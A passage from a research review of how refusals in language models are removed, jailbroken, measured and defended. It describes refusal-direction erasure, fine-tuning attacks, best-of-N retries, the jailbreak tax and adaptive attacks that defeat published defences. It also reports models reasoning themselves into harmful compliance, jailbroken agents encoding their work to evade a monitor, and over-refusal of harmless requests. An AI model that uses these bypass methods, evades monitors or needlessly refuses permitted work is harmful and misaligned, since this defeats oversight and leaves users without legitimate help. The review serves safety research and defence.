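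Anyone who has a model's weights can make the erasure permanent. This needs no further training or examples of harmful answers, and it cost less than $5 for a model with 70 billion weights. Models kept most of their abilities. Llama-3 70B's score fell from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU and from 91.2% to 90.8% on school mathematics. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, consistently fell by a few points. This may be because some of its questions concern misinformation and stereotypes, which are close to topics that models refuse.

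The refusal direction also connects tampering with jailbreaks. Arditi and colleagues measured the effect of adding a jailbreak string after a harmful request to a small model. The string reduced activations along the refusal direction to about the level of a harmless request, while a random string of the same length had little effect. In this case, the prompt temporarily suppressed what tampering removes permanently. The researchers tested only one string on one model, so other jailbreaks may well work differently.

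Later studies have found that "a single direction" is too simple a description of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons, because the model lacks an ability, and because the request is unclear. Each kind had its own direction, and erasing one direction left some components of refusal in place. But pushing the model along any of these directions had much the same effect, making it refuse more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. The study's explanation is that the kinds of refusal share a common core and differ partly in style.

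*Minionese* (2026) summarises other work that found families of directions that can each control refusal. That work also found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, so a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Arditi and colleagues had cautioned that their direction might represent something like "danger" instead of refusal. Even so, erasing that one direction was enough to make the models they tested comply.

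A developer that runs the model itself may be able to detect harmful requests with an activation probe, if the model's activations still distinguish them after its refusals fail. A company that offers fine-tuning can also try to protect the parts of the model that produce refusals. *RefusalGuard* (2026) did this while training models on school mathematics, which weakens refusals under ordinary LoRA. The models kept much more of their safety than with ordinary LoRA, and their mathematics scores were competitive. Someone who has downloaded the weights can bypass both measures. Training on more refusals of the usual kind before release doesn't look promising either, because Guo and colleagues' 10,000 extra examples quickly lost their effect.

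### How the two routes compare

| | Jailbreak | Fine-tuning through a service | Changing downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of getting past refusals | Often little, but some methods need new work for each request | Under $0.20 for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023 | Under $200 in 2023 and under $5 in 2024 for a model with 70 billion weights |
| Effect on later requests | None, unless the attacker uses a jailbreak again | Applies to every request to the customised model | Applies to every request to that copy and any copies of it |
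| Access needed | A chat window | An account with the service | The weights, and hardware to run them |
| What the developer can see | Requests and answers | Training examples, requests and answers | Nothing |
| What the developer can undo | It can retrain the model, add filters or close the account | It can withdraw the customised model | Nothing |

Tampering's main advantage is that it works on every later request. The jailbreak in the earlier ten-step example had only about an 11% chance of getting correct help with every step. Lermen and colleagues' model refused 0.6% of requests, so by the same calculation it would answer ten in a row about 94% of the time, though the answers could still be wrong. When the researchers tried a simple jailbreak on the unmodified Llama 2-Chat models, those models still refused 35% to 55% of the time.

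More elaborate jailbreaks can match tampering on a single request. In Arditi and colleagues' comparison on 159 harmful requests, erasing the refusal direction from Qwen 7B succeeded 79.2% of the time, and an automated search that produced a new prompt for each request succeeded 79.5% of the time. On Llama-2 7B with the developer's system instructions in place, the search succeeded more often (34.5%) than erasing the direction (22.6%). Without those instructions, the tampered model's rate rose to 79.9%, and anyone who holds the weights can leave the instructions out.

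Jailbreaks have the advantage of working on closed models, which are usually the most capable, and the attacker doesn't need any hardware. Removing refusals may be cheap, but running a very large model is expensive. Kimi K3 is too big for a home computer, although CTC West Point notes that someone could run a version without refusals as a service in a permissive country and sell access. It also warns that removing refusals from the largest models often makes their answers worse. The gap in ability between open-weight and closed models gives limited protection, because the best open-weight models are only several months behind, according to *TamperBench*.

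The routes differ most in what the developer can do afterwards. A jailbreaker sends every request to the developer, who can study it and respond. A customer of a fine-tuning service must also hand over the training examples, which the developer can screen. Screening can miss harmful examples, as OpenAI's checks did in 2023 with those that Qi, Zeng and colleagues submitted. When someone downloads the weights and runs the model themselves, the developer sees neither the requests nor the training examples.

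A developer can still find out before release what its model could do without refusals. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss-120b by fine-tuning it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The fine-tuned model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the company's threshold for high risk. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that on most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well. These results contributed to the decision to release the model. They are weak evidence about later models, since a more capable one could cross the threshold once somebody removed its refusals.

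## How is the success of an attack or a defence measured?

Most of the results so far have been attack success rates, meaning the share of harmful requests on which an attack obtains a harmful answer. This rate depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets and on who or what decides that an answer is harmful, so two studies can report very different rates for the same attack on the same model. A low rate doesn't by itself show that a defence is good, because a model that answered every question with nonsense would score 0%.

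### Counting the attempts

Suppose a jailbreak has a 1% chance of working each time. A test with one attempt per request would give an attack success rate of about 1%, and the model would look very safe. But a program can try again for next to nothing. If p is the chance of success on each independent try, the chance that all n tries fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

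With p = 0.01 and n = 100, this comes to about 63%. With 392 tries it is 98%.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a study that had reported success rates of 89% for one attack and 31% for another. The first attack counted as successful if any of 392 answers to a request was harmful, while the second got only one answer per request. Because the two rates measured different things, the gap between them doesn't show which attack was better.

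Chouldechova and colleagues also gave Llama 2 7B Chat each of 160 requests 50 times, without a jailbreak and with the model's randomness turned up. They got at least one answer that counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. In an earlier comparison that also allowed about 50 attempts, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on the same model, and most of the others scored less than 60%. The two studies used different graders, so their numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, anyone who proposes a new jailbreak should probably show that it works better than repeating the request without one.

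The formula also assumes that every request has the same chance of success. Three models could each give a harmful answer to 1% of requests in a test with one attempt per request, but differ when an attacker makes 100 attempts per request. On the first model, every request has a 1% chance of success, so 100 attempts succeed on 63% of requests. On the second, half the requests have a 2% chance and the other half never work, so the rate is 43%. On the third, one request in 100 always works and the rest never do, so the rate stays at 1% however many attempts the attacker makes.

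Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tried to predict the result of many attempts from the result of a few. They assumed that the chances for different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. It follows that the share of requests still unanswered shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where N is the number of tries and α depends on how many requests have a chance close to zero. If ASR(n) is the measured success rate after n tries, the prediction for N tries is

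ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)^α

For example, if 100 tries succeed on 80% of requests and α is 0.4, then 1,000 tries should succeed on about 92%.

From 100 tries on each of 159 requests, this method predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which estimated p for each request separately and put it into the first formula, was off by 12.0 points. It did worse because it sets p to zero for any request that failed all 100 tries, even if the true chance is 0.5% and at least one of 1,000 tries would almost certainly succeed. However, *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success rates follow such a simple law, so predictions far beyond the number of tries tested need some caution.

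The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one of Feng and colleagues' attacks started with a lower success rate than another but overtook it within 15 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on 93% of requests and the other on 75%.

Reporting both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeds is more informative than reporting either alone. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives both for an automated search. Individual attempts rarely worked in any area tested. A persistent search could break fewer than half of the biological and chemical scenarios, but it could break most of the scenarios in the other areas, which included cyberattacks and influence operations.

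Some attackers need a jailbreak that works reliably, perhaps because they can't tell a good answer from a bad one. *The Great Pretender* (2026) therefore counts an attack as successful on a request only if it works on every repeat. An attack with an 80% chance of success on each try will almost certainly work at least once in five tries, but has only a 33% chance of working all five times.

Even a careful count of attempts leaves out how much work it took to find the jailbreak and whether the attacker adapted it to the defence.

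### Judging the answers

The easiest way to judge an answer is to search it for stock refusal phrases and count anything without them as a success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with two others, using eight attacks on three small open-weight models. Translating requests into less common languages had the highest success rate of the eight by phrase matching, 96.0%, but the lowest, 2.7%, when another language model graded the answers against written criteria. The researchers read 50 of these answers from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

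They also gave Llama 2-7B-Chat 50 harmful requests without any jailbreak. The model refused every request when asked once. When they repeated each request 100 times, the success rate was 100% by phrase matching, 50% by the written criteria, and about 42% by one researcher's informal reading. Repetition did get harmful answers from a model that had seemed safe, but phrase matching gave a success rate more than twice as high as the researcher's reading.

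The written criteria came from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. StrongREJECT is a set of test requests and a rubric, meaning a list of criteria that a grader applies to every answer. The grader, usually a language model, first decides whether the answer is a refusal. It then rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5, and rescales these ratings to run from 0 to 1. The score is

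(1 − r) × (s + c) / 2

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, s is specificity and c is convincingness. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 2 for convincingness gets rescaled ratings of 0.75 and 0.25, and a score of 0.5. A refusal scores zero, and so does a willing answer with the lowest rating on both criteria.

To check the rubric, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 answers. The rubric's scores differed from the human ratings by 0.077 on average, compared with 0.580 for phrase matching. Phrase matching also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

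Measured success depends on the requests as well as the grading. StrongREJECT has 313 requests that leading models normally refuse and whose answers can be checked. Other collections are less carefully put together. AdvBench is widely used, but 24 of its 520 requests ask for instructions for making a bomb, so a model's response to that one topic has a lot of weight in the result. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities in the collection of 160 requests, and found that answering only one of them would clearly break OpenAI's policy.

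Graders still disagree badly on difficult answers. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (*JailMeter*, 2026) collected 330 answers that contained no refusal phrase, all given in response to jailbreak prompts. They labelled an answer a success only if it addressed the original request completely and clearly, and about 22% did. One existing grader identified 98.6% of these successes, but roughly three quarters of the answers it counted as successes were failures. The StrongREJECT rubric counted far fewer failures as successes but identified only 25.7% of the successes. Another grader identified none of the successes, yet it still classified 77.9% of the answers correctly because most of them were failures.

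Huang and colleagues' grader removes irrelevant text from an answer before judging it. Its judgements matched their own labels 97.3% of the time, but they also chose the definition of success, so the grader might do less well under someone else's definition.

The effect of a grader's mistakes is easy to calculate. Let a be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the measured rate is

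t × a + f × (1 − a)

If a is 5%, t is 90% and f is 10%, the measured rate is 14%, nearly three times the true rate. The grader's mistakes also build up over repeated attempts. Suppose a grader wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as harmful and checks 100 answers to each request. By the same arithmetic as before, about 63% of requests would count as successes even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

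A comparison that uses one grader throughout can still be unfair, because the grader's mistakes may depend on the style of the answers. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that each have a true attack success rate of 50%, and a grader that is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on each model's answers. They recommend reporting a grader's errors separately for each model and each attack.

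### What a defence costs

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so tests of a defence also need harmless requests, preferably ones that look harmful, such as a nurse's question about an overdose. The safety training described earlier, which made a small reasoning model refuse many harmless requests, would have scored perfectly on a test with only openly harmful ones.

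Even a low rate of false refusals affects many people, because nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter blocks 95% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones. About 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless. To reduce that share to half, the developer would have to cut the false refusal rate to about 0.01%.

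Defences also use computing power, which the developer pays for on every request. A second model that reads all prompts and answers adds computation, and it delays the response if it has to finish before the user sees anything. A defence that writes five answers and compares them uses about five times as much computing power as writing one. For a company with a billion users, one defence may therefore be much more expensive to run than another with the same attack success rate and the same false refusals.

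A defence can also damage the model, which can make the defence look stronger than it is. When Huang and colleagues retested 11 jailbreaks on 12 models, the attacks sometimes succeeded less often on smaller models than on larger ones. The smaller models often couldn't follow the jailbreaks' complicated instructions, so their answers were incoherent or off topic.

A defence could also lower the attack success rate by making a capable model worse. Suppose a model answers 80% of technical questions correctly, and a test counts a jailbreak as successful only if the answer is correct. If a defence reduces the model's accuracy to 40%, the attack success rate halves without any extra refusals, but honest users also get half as many correct answers. This damage would improve the defence's score under better graders, which give zero to both useless answers and refusals, but not under phrase matching,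 which still counts a bad answer as a successful attack.

Ordinary tests, given with and without the defence, can show whether it makes the model less useful. They should include harmless questions on the subject the defence restricts, because a model can lose much of its knowledge of biology and still do well on a broad test of knowledge. Tampering can also damage a model, so some tests of tamper resistance count an attack as a failure if the model loses too much of its usefulness.

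### The jailbreak tax

Jailbreaks can also make a model's answers worse. Souly and colleagues suspected this after reading useless answers from models that had complied. They tested it by applying 37 jailbreaks to requests the models would have answered anyway: harmful requests for Dolphin, a model without safety training, and harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at stopping other models from refusing tended to reduce the quality of the answers most.

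Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave the effect its name and a definition. It is hard to measure on real harmful requests, since few people can say whether instructions for a weapon are correct, and nobody outside the developer usually knows how well the model would have answered without its safeguards. The researchers avoided both problems by using harmless questions with known answers. They got Llama 3.1 models to refuse questions about biology or mathematics, either through system instructions or through fine-tuning, and then jailbroke them. The tax is

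(B − J) / B

where B is the original model's accuracy and J is the share of correct answers among those the jailbroken model gives. If B is 80% and J is 60%, the tax is 25%. Refusals don't count towards J, so an attack that rarely works can still have a low tax.

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model, so the researchers reworded school mathematics problems to be about subjects it already tended to refuse, such as bombs. To make sure that the rewording hadn't spoiled the problems, they made a second version about harmless subjects such as unicorns and kept only the problems that the model could solve in that form.

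The tax, meaning the share of its accuracy that a model loses under an attack, varied widely between attacks. On school mathematics, an attack in which another language model rewrites the prompt reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy by 91%, from 93.9% of problems solved to about 8%. The highest loss in the study was 92%. Long runs of examples and fine-tuning reduced the model's accuracy very little. The tax therefore came from the particular attack and not from the training to refuse. There was no clear link between how often an attack worked and how much accuracy the model lost.

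The largest loss on Claude 3.5 Haiku was 26%. In one example from the study, a model correctly calculated that one worker would earn 20 kilograms more cargo than another. When the same problem was about smuggling drugs and came with a jailbreak, the model answered 7 instead of 20.

Nikolić and colleagues expected that more capable models might lose less accuracy when jailbroken, but this loss, the "jailbreak tax", was about the same for Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. It also didn't clearly rise with the difficulty of the maths problems. If these results had held generally, developers could have taken some comfort, because a jailbroken model would have been a much less competent assistant.

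### Why newer models lose less

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found much smaller losses in the best models they tested. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and measured the models' accuracy on five sets of harmless biology questions. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. Opus 4.6, when allowed to reason for as long as possible, lost 7.7%.

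| Biology test | Haiku 4.5: normal → jailbroken | Loss | Opus 4.6, maximum thinking: normal → jailbroken | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 64.6% → 39.1% | 39% | 92.4% → 87.3% | 6% |
| WMDP Bio (knowledge relevant to weapons) | 82.2% → 55.1% | 33% | 89.9% → 87.8% | 2% |
| VCT Text (practical virology) | 47.9% → 32.7% | 32% | 71.9% → 67.4% | 6% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7% → 37.5% | 30% | 66.7% → 66.7% | 0% |
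| CloningScenarios (planning DNA cloning) | 57.6% → 39.7% | 31% | 97.0% → 73.2% | 25% |

Most of Opus 4.6's average loss comes from CloningScenarios. On the other four tests, it lost about 3.5% on average. Even when jailbroken, it beat the normal scores of Sonnet 4.5, an earlier and less capable model, on all five tests.

The two studies probably disagree because they used different attacks as well as different models. The largest losses in the 2025 study came from attacks in which another model rewrites the prompt. The researchers told that model not to change the question itself, but the rewriting may still have introduced confusion that a more capable target couldn't resolve. None of the 28 jailbreaks in the 2026 study needs a language model to write it. Of these, 19 encode the question, and a more capable model can decode more of them. In a sample of answers from three Claude models,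 decoding success correlated strongly with accuracy (0.79).

Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and counted the best result for each jailbreak and test. This is closer to what a skilled attacker would do, and it gives a lower jailbreak tax than an attacker with one fixed approach would face. But they used the same method for every model, so it doesn't explain the difference between Haiku and Opus.

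The tax was generally larger on tasks that require reasoning. To measure how much reasoning a test requires, Zhu and colleagues compared the models' normal accuracy when they answered immediately with their accuracy when they reasoned first. Reasoning added about 25 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and only 1 on WMDP Bio. The average loss across all the models was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP Bio. Handling the jailbreak may use capacity that the model needs for the problem, and small mistakes may then build up over several steps. Zhu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and five sets of questions are too few to establish the pattern firmly.

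The jailbreaks that get past a developer's classifiers aren't always the ones that reduce a model's accuracy most, so a low average tax still matters. Most of the 28 jailbreaks failed against Anthropic's classifiers, and some of the complicated codes that got through reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. But the strongest attack, an automated search called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, got 92% to 100% of a set of 25 harmful biology prompts past the classifiers, depending on the model, and reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking by only 2%. The versions of the attack that were better at getting past the classifiers didn't reduce accuracy any more than the rest.

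Jailbreaks may reduce a model's performance considerably more when it works as an agent. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training 30 open-ended biology tasks that required it to use tools and delegate work to other agents. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by an average of 40.0%, with losses ranging from 1.7% to 75.6%. On question sets, the same model lost 8% to 15% of its score, however much reasoning the questions required.

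The 40% figure could be too high or too low for a real attack. The researchers wanted the agents to encode all their work so that a monitor couldn't read it, but the agents did so in 27.5% to 76.5% of their turns, depending on the jailbreak. A monitor would have noticed the other turns. Encoding everything might have reduced accuracy further, while an attacker who spent longer adapting the jailbreaks to agents might have lost less accuracy.

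Even a small loss of accuracy can matter in a long project like the earlier ten-step example. A model that is right 90% of the time at each step has a 35% chance of getting all ten right. A relative loss of 7.7% in accuracy at each step reduces that chance to about 16%, and a loss of 33.1% reduces it to less than 1%.

Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on the jailbreak tax in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a model is safe enough to release. A developer who wants to assume that jailbroken answers will be worse should first measure the loss for the particular model, jailbreak and task. The study covers only Claude models and uses harmless questions in place of harmful ones, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other systems. The advice doesn't depend on those percentages, because one effective jailbreak with a low tax would disprove the assumption.

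## Can a model be trained to refuse however it is asked?

Nobody has yet shown that it can. Researchers have tried to make refusals more reliable with better system instructions and several kinds of extra training, and many of these defences stopped nearly every attack in their developers' own tests. Those tests mostly used static attacks, which are fixed in advance, rather than adaptive attacks, which the attacker adjusts to the particular defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, and most failed more than 90% of the time. One training method from 2026 has held up much better, though against a less powerful attacker.

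### Protective system prompts

Adding safety rules to the system instructions takes fewer resources than any other defence. It needs no training and very little extra computation. The simplest version is a reminder to refuse harmful requests. Robust prompt optimisation (RPO), published in 2024, instead uses a program to search for wording that makes the model refuse a collection of known attacks.

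Nasr and colleagues tested RPO on HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. Two kinds of automated adaptive attack succeeded 96% and 98% of the time. The successful attacks were of the same types that work on an undefended model. So carefully chosen wording can block a fixed list of attacks, but a new prompt can get past it.

Extra instructions can also make a model less useful. The same study tested Spotlighting, a defence against prompt injection that marks the trusted parts of the text. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed about as many ordinary tasks with it as without it, but Llama 3.3 70B's completion rate fell from 57% to 39%.

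### Training on known attacks

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model and trains it to refuse the prompts that work. R2D2 does this with an automated search for a string of tokens that makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compared a Mistral model trained this way with an ordinary Mistral chat model. The search succeeded on 7.8% of requests with the R2D2 model and 88.7% with the ordinary one. But an attack in which another language model rewrites the prompt still succeeded on 59.9% of requests with the R2D2 model, compared with 69.5% for the ordinary one. The R2D2 model also scored lower on a test of conversation quality, with 6.00 out of 10 against the ordinary model's 7.60. The two models differed in other parts of their training, so R2D2 may not account for the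 whole gap.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, measured false refusals using harmless requests written in the style of harmful ones. Llama 2 7B complied with 97.6% of them before R2D2 and 93.8% afterwards. Extra refusal training without any attacks had almost the same effect (93.6%), so the attacks probably didn't cause the increase in false refusals. R2D2's clearer drawback is that it took about 6,500 times as much computation as the plain refusal training, because it has to search for new attack strings during training.

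### Latent adversarial training

The search is slow because text comes in separate tokens, so a program can't change a prompt by a tiny amount and see whether that helps. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) avoids this problem by attacking the model's activations, which a program can adjust gradually. The hope is that one change to the activations can stand in for many prompts, including some nobody has thought of yet.

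*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives a compact version of the training objective:

min over θ, max over δ with ‖δ‖ < ε, of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) − L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)

Here x is a harmful request, y is a refusal and ỹ is a harmful answer. The function f turns the request into activations, and g turns the activations into probabilities for the answer. The loss L is lower when the model gives an answer a higher probability. The simulated attacker chooses δ, a change to the activations that makes the refusal less likely and the harmful answer more likely. Training adjusts the weights θ so that the model refuses anyway. The limit ε keeps δ small, because an attacker who could change the activations freely could probably force almost any answer.

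Sheshadri and colleagues combined this method with refusal training and with similar attacks on the model's input. On Llama 3 8B, this cut the success rate of supplying the start of a harmful answer from 48.8% to 6.8%, and of automated search for a string of tokens from 19.7% to 0.9%. The model still complied with 99.8% of the harmless requests, but its score on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. On Llama 2, compliance with harmless requests fell from 97.6% to 96.2%, and the training took about 700 times less computation than R2D2. The researchers could still jailbreak the defended Llama 3 model by hand, though they found it fairly hard.

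### Circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues took a different approach, which they call circuit breakers. Instead of teaching the model to recognise attacks, they train it so that its internal processing breaks down when it starts to produce harmful content. An attacker who gets past the refusal should then receive nonsense. The training uses harmful text x and harmless text z, and minimises

c₁ × max(0, cos(h′(x), h(x))) + c₂ × ‖h′(z) − h(z)‖

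where h gives the original model's activations and h′ gives those of the model in training. The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term therefore pushes the activations for harmful text away from the ones the original model used to write it, and stops pushing once they are at right angles. The second term keeps the activations for harmless text where they were. At the start, c₁ has its full value and c₂ is zero. By the end of training the two are equal, so the emphasis moves gradually from disrupting harmful text to preserving everything else.

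The harmful examples often contain only the answer, without the request that led to it. This teaches the model to break down at the harmful content itself, whatever prompt came before. The average success rate across nine attacks and the same requests without any attack fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on a Mistral model and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 8B, with hardly any loss on tests of ability. False refusals on real conversations with chatbots rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3. The increase for Llama 3 would be quite noticeable in a product with many users.

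Later tests were less favourable. *AnchorRep* (2026) found that the published Llama 3 model scored better on conversation quality than the original, an unusual result after safety training. When the researchers repeated the training from the published recipe, the score fell slightly. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reports a 100% success rate for a modified attack on the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. Zou and colleagues had reported 9.6% for an attack of this type on Llama 3. The attack requires access to the model's internals, so by itself it is weak evidence of what someone with only chat access could do. But gradual escalation over several turns needs only ordinary messages, and *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) describes it as highly effective against circuit breakers.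 The original study had looked only at single-turn conversations.

### Reasoning about the policy

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, trains a model to remember its developer's safety policy and reason about it. Putting the whole policy in front of every request would make prompts long and answers slow, and the model might still miss the relevant rule. According to *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), a strong reasoning model first receives each request with the relevant policies and writes out its reasoning and an answer. The developer then trains the model being aligned on this reasoning and these answers, without showing it the policy, and follows this with reinforcement learning. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) replaces the detailed policy with simple rules and example cases.

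OpenAI trained o1-mini with deliberative alignment. The model resisted most of the jailbreaks in Xu and colleagues' comparison but often complied when the request was hidden in another task. The increase in false refusals seems to depend heavily on the model and the training, and it was very large for the small reasoning model described earlier.

A model's reasoning can also lead it away from a refusal. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found that after harmless training in reasoning, models sometimes reasoned their way into complying with harmful requests, without anyone trying to trick them. A small amount of training in safety reasoning largely fixed this. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that poorly aligned models recognised a harmful request and leaned towards refusing for most of their reasoning, but that this tendency dropped sharply just before the answer. It remains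 unclear whether longer reasoning helps a model resist a deliberate attack or just gives the attacker more to exploit.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, chose 12 defences from four families and attacked each with the automated method they thought most likely to work. The automated attackers received the defended system's responses and, in some tests, a description of the defence. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand.

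| Family | Defence | Meant to stop | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| System instructions | RPO | Jailbreaks | 96% and 98% |
| System instructions | Spotlighting | Prompt injection | 99% |
| System instructions | Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt injection | 95% |
| Training | Circuit breakers | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Prompt injection | 100% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | Prompt injection | 96% |
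| Filters | Protect AI | Prompt injection | 90% |
| Filters | PromptGuard | Prompt injection | 94% |
| Filters | Model Armor | Prompt injection | 90% |
| Filters | PIGuard | Prompt injection | 71% |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel | Prompt injection | Bypassed in every case |
| Hidden checks | MELON | Prompt injection | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

The figures for the filters, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching are for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted text. The last two defences run a test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign's developers, for example, reported 2% on the static attacks in a standard benchmark.

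The researchers also ran a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. Contestants beat all 40 challenges, which covered several defences and models. At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the automated search also attempted. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and the best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%. Most submissions failed, though. In the challenges that used MELON, no more than 2.4% of submissions worked on any model. A system can therefore resist almost everyone who tries and still fail against a few persistent or talented people.

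Only two of the 12 defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, and the contest was entirely about prompt injection, so the study provides much broader evidence about injection than about users who misuse a model themselves. But both jailbreak defences failed almost completely against attacks that used ordinary text.

The underlying model also made a big difference. The search succeeded against GPT-5 Mini in 75% of scenarios with no defence, and in 47% to 81% with the various defences. Nasr and colleagues think a larger budget would have raised these figures. Even so, GPT-5 Mini with no defence resisted the search better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with almost any defence.

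### Why static tests mislead

GPT-5 Mini also shows how little a static test can reveal. The benchmark's fixed attack never worked on the model even without a defence, so the attack success rate would have been 0% with any defence, including one that did nothing.

A fixed prompt has usually worked on some earlier model, and developers may have trained against it since. The test result then depends on which old prompts the tester picks. Luo and Han (2026, *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*) found that three well-known role-play prompts never worked on GPT-4o, while an attack that hides the request in a structured format worked on 98% of requests. The second attack got more attempts (36 against 5), but that can't explain much of the gap, because plain requests with 36 attempts succeeded only 8% of the time.

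A fixed prompt also does not change in response to the defence. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) points out that an attacker who reads each reply can learn where the defence works and where it fails. Consistent with this, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that static disguises almost always failed against recent Claude models, and that adaptive attacks accounted for most of the remaining successes.

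Researchers working on image classifiers had the same problem years ago. Someone can alter a photograph so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the classifier mistakes a cat for a lorry. Researchers published many defences at leading conferences, and others regularly broke them with variations on simple, known attacks. Training on a fixed collection of altered images didn't help for long. Generating new alterations against the current version of the classifier throughout training helped more, but it protected mainly against the kinds of alteration used.

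R2D2 and latent adversarial training follow that approach, but neither was among the 12 defences, so the study doesn't show how well they would do against the same attackers. The problem may be harder for them than it was for image classifiers, because someone who alters an image can change each pixel only slightly, while a jailbreaker can write anything. Programs that needed little computation were also far better than people at finding attacks on image classifiers, whereas skilled people still found attacks on language models that automated methods missed. A defence that survives an automated attack may therefore still fail against a person.

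### What an attack costs

A fairly serious limitation of the study is that it tested whether each defence could be broken but not how much effort that took. This was deliberate. Security researchers traditionally assume that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power, and Nasr and colleagues don't count a defence as secure if a cluster of chips can beat it in a day. They allowed their attackers many attempts. The search could make 800 queries per scenario, and the method used on circuit breakers ran 32 sessions of five attempts for each request.

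Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, reply that real attackers have limited budgets, so a defence can be useful if it makes attacks exceed those budgets. If one model complies with a harmful request on the first attempt and another only on the tenth, both have an attack success rate of 100% after ten attempts, although the second took ten times as many attempts to break.

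They measure effort by counting arithmetic operations. Running a model with N weights on L tokens takes about 2 × N × L operations, so a model with 8 billion weights needs about 4.8 trillion operations to write 300 tokens. They add up the operations used by the target, the attacker's model and the judge, and record the total at which an attack has succeeded on half of the requests.

By this measure, safety training gave uneven results. Qwen3-4B has a version with extra reinforcement learning for safety. An attack that rewrites prompts with another language model needed 31 trillion operations against the ordinary version and 45 trillion against the one with extra training. But the search for a string of tokens succeeded within ten steps on 36% of requests against the ordinary version and 67% against the other. Training for other purposes can also reduce the computation an attack needs. Simple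 template jailbreaks of Tulu 3, an open model whose developers published each stage of its training, needed 52 trillion operations after the first stage of fine-tuning and 26 trillion after the last.

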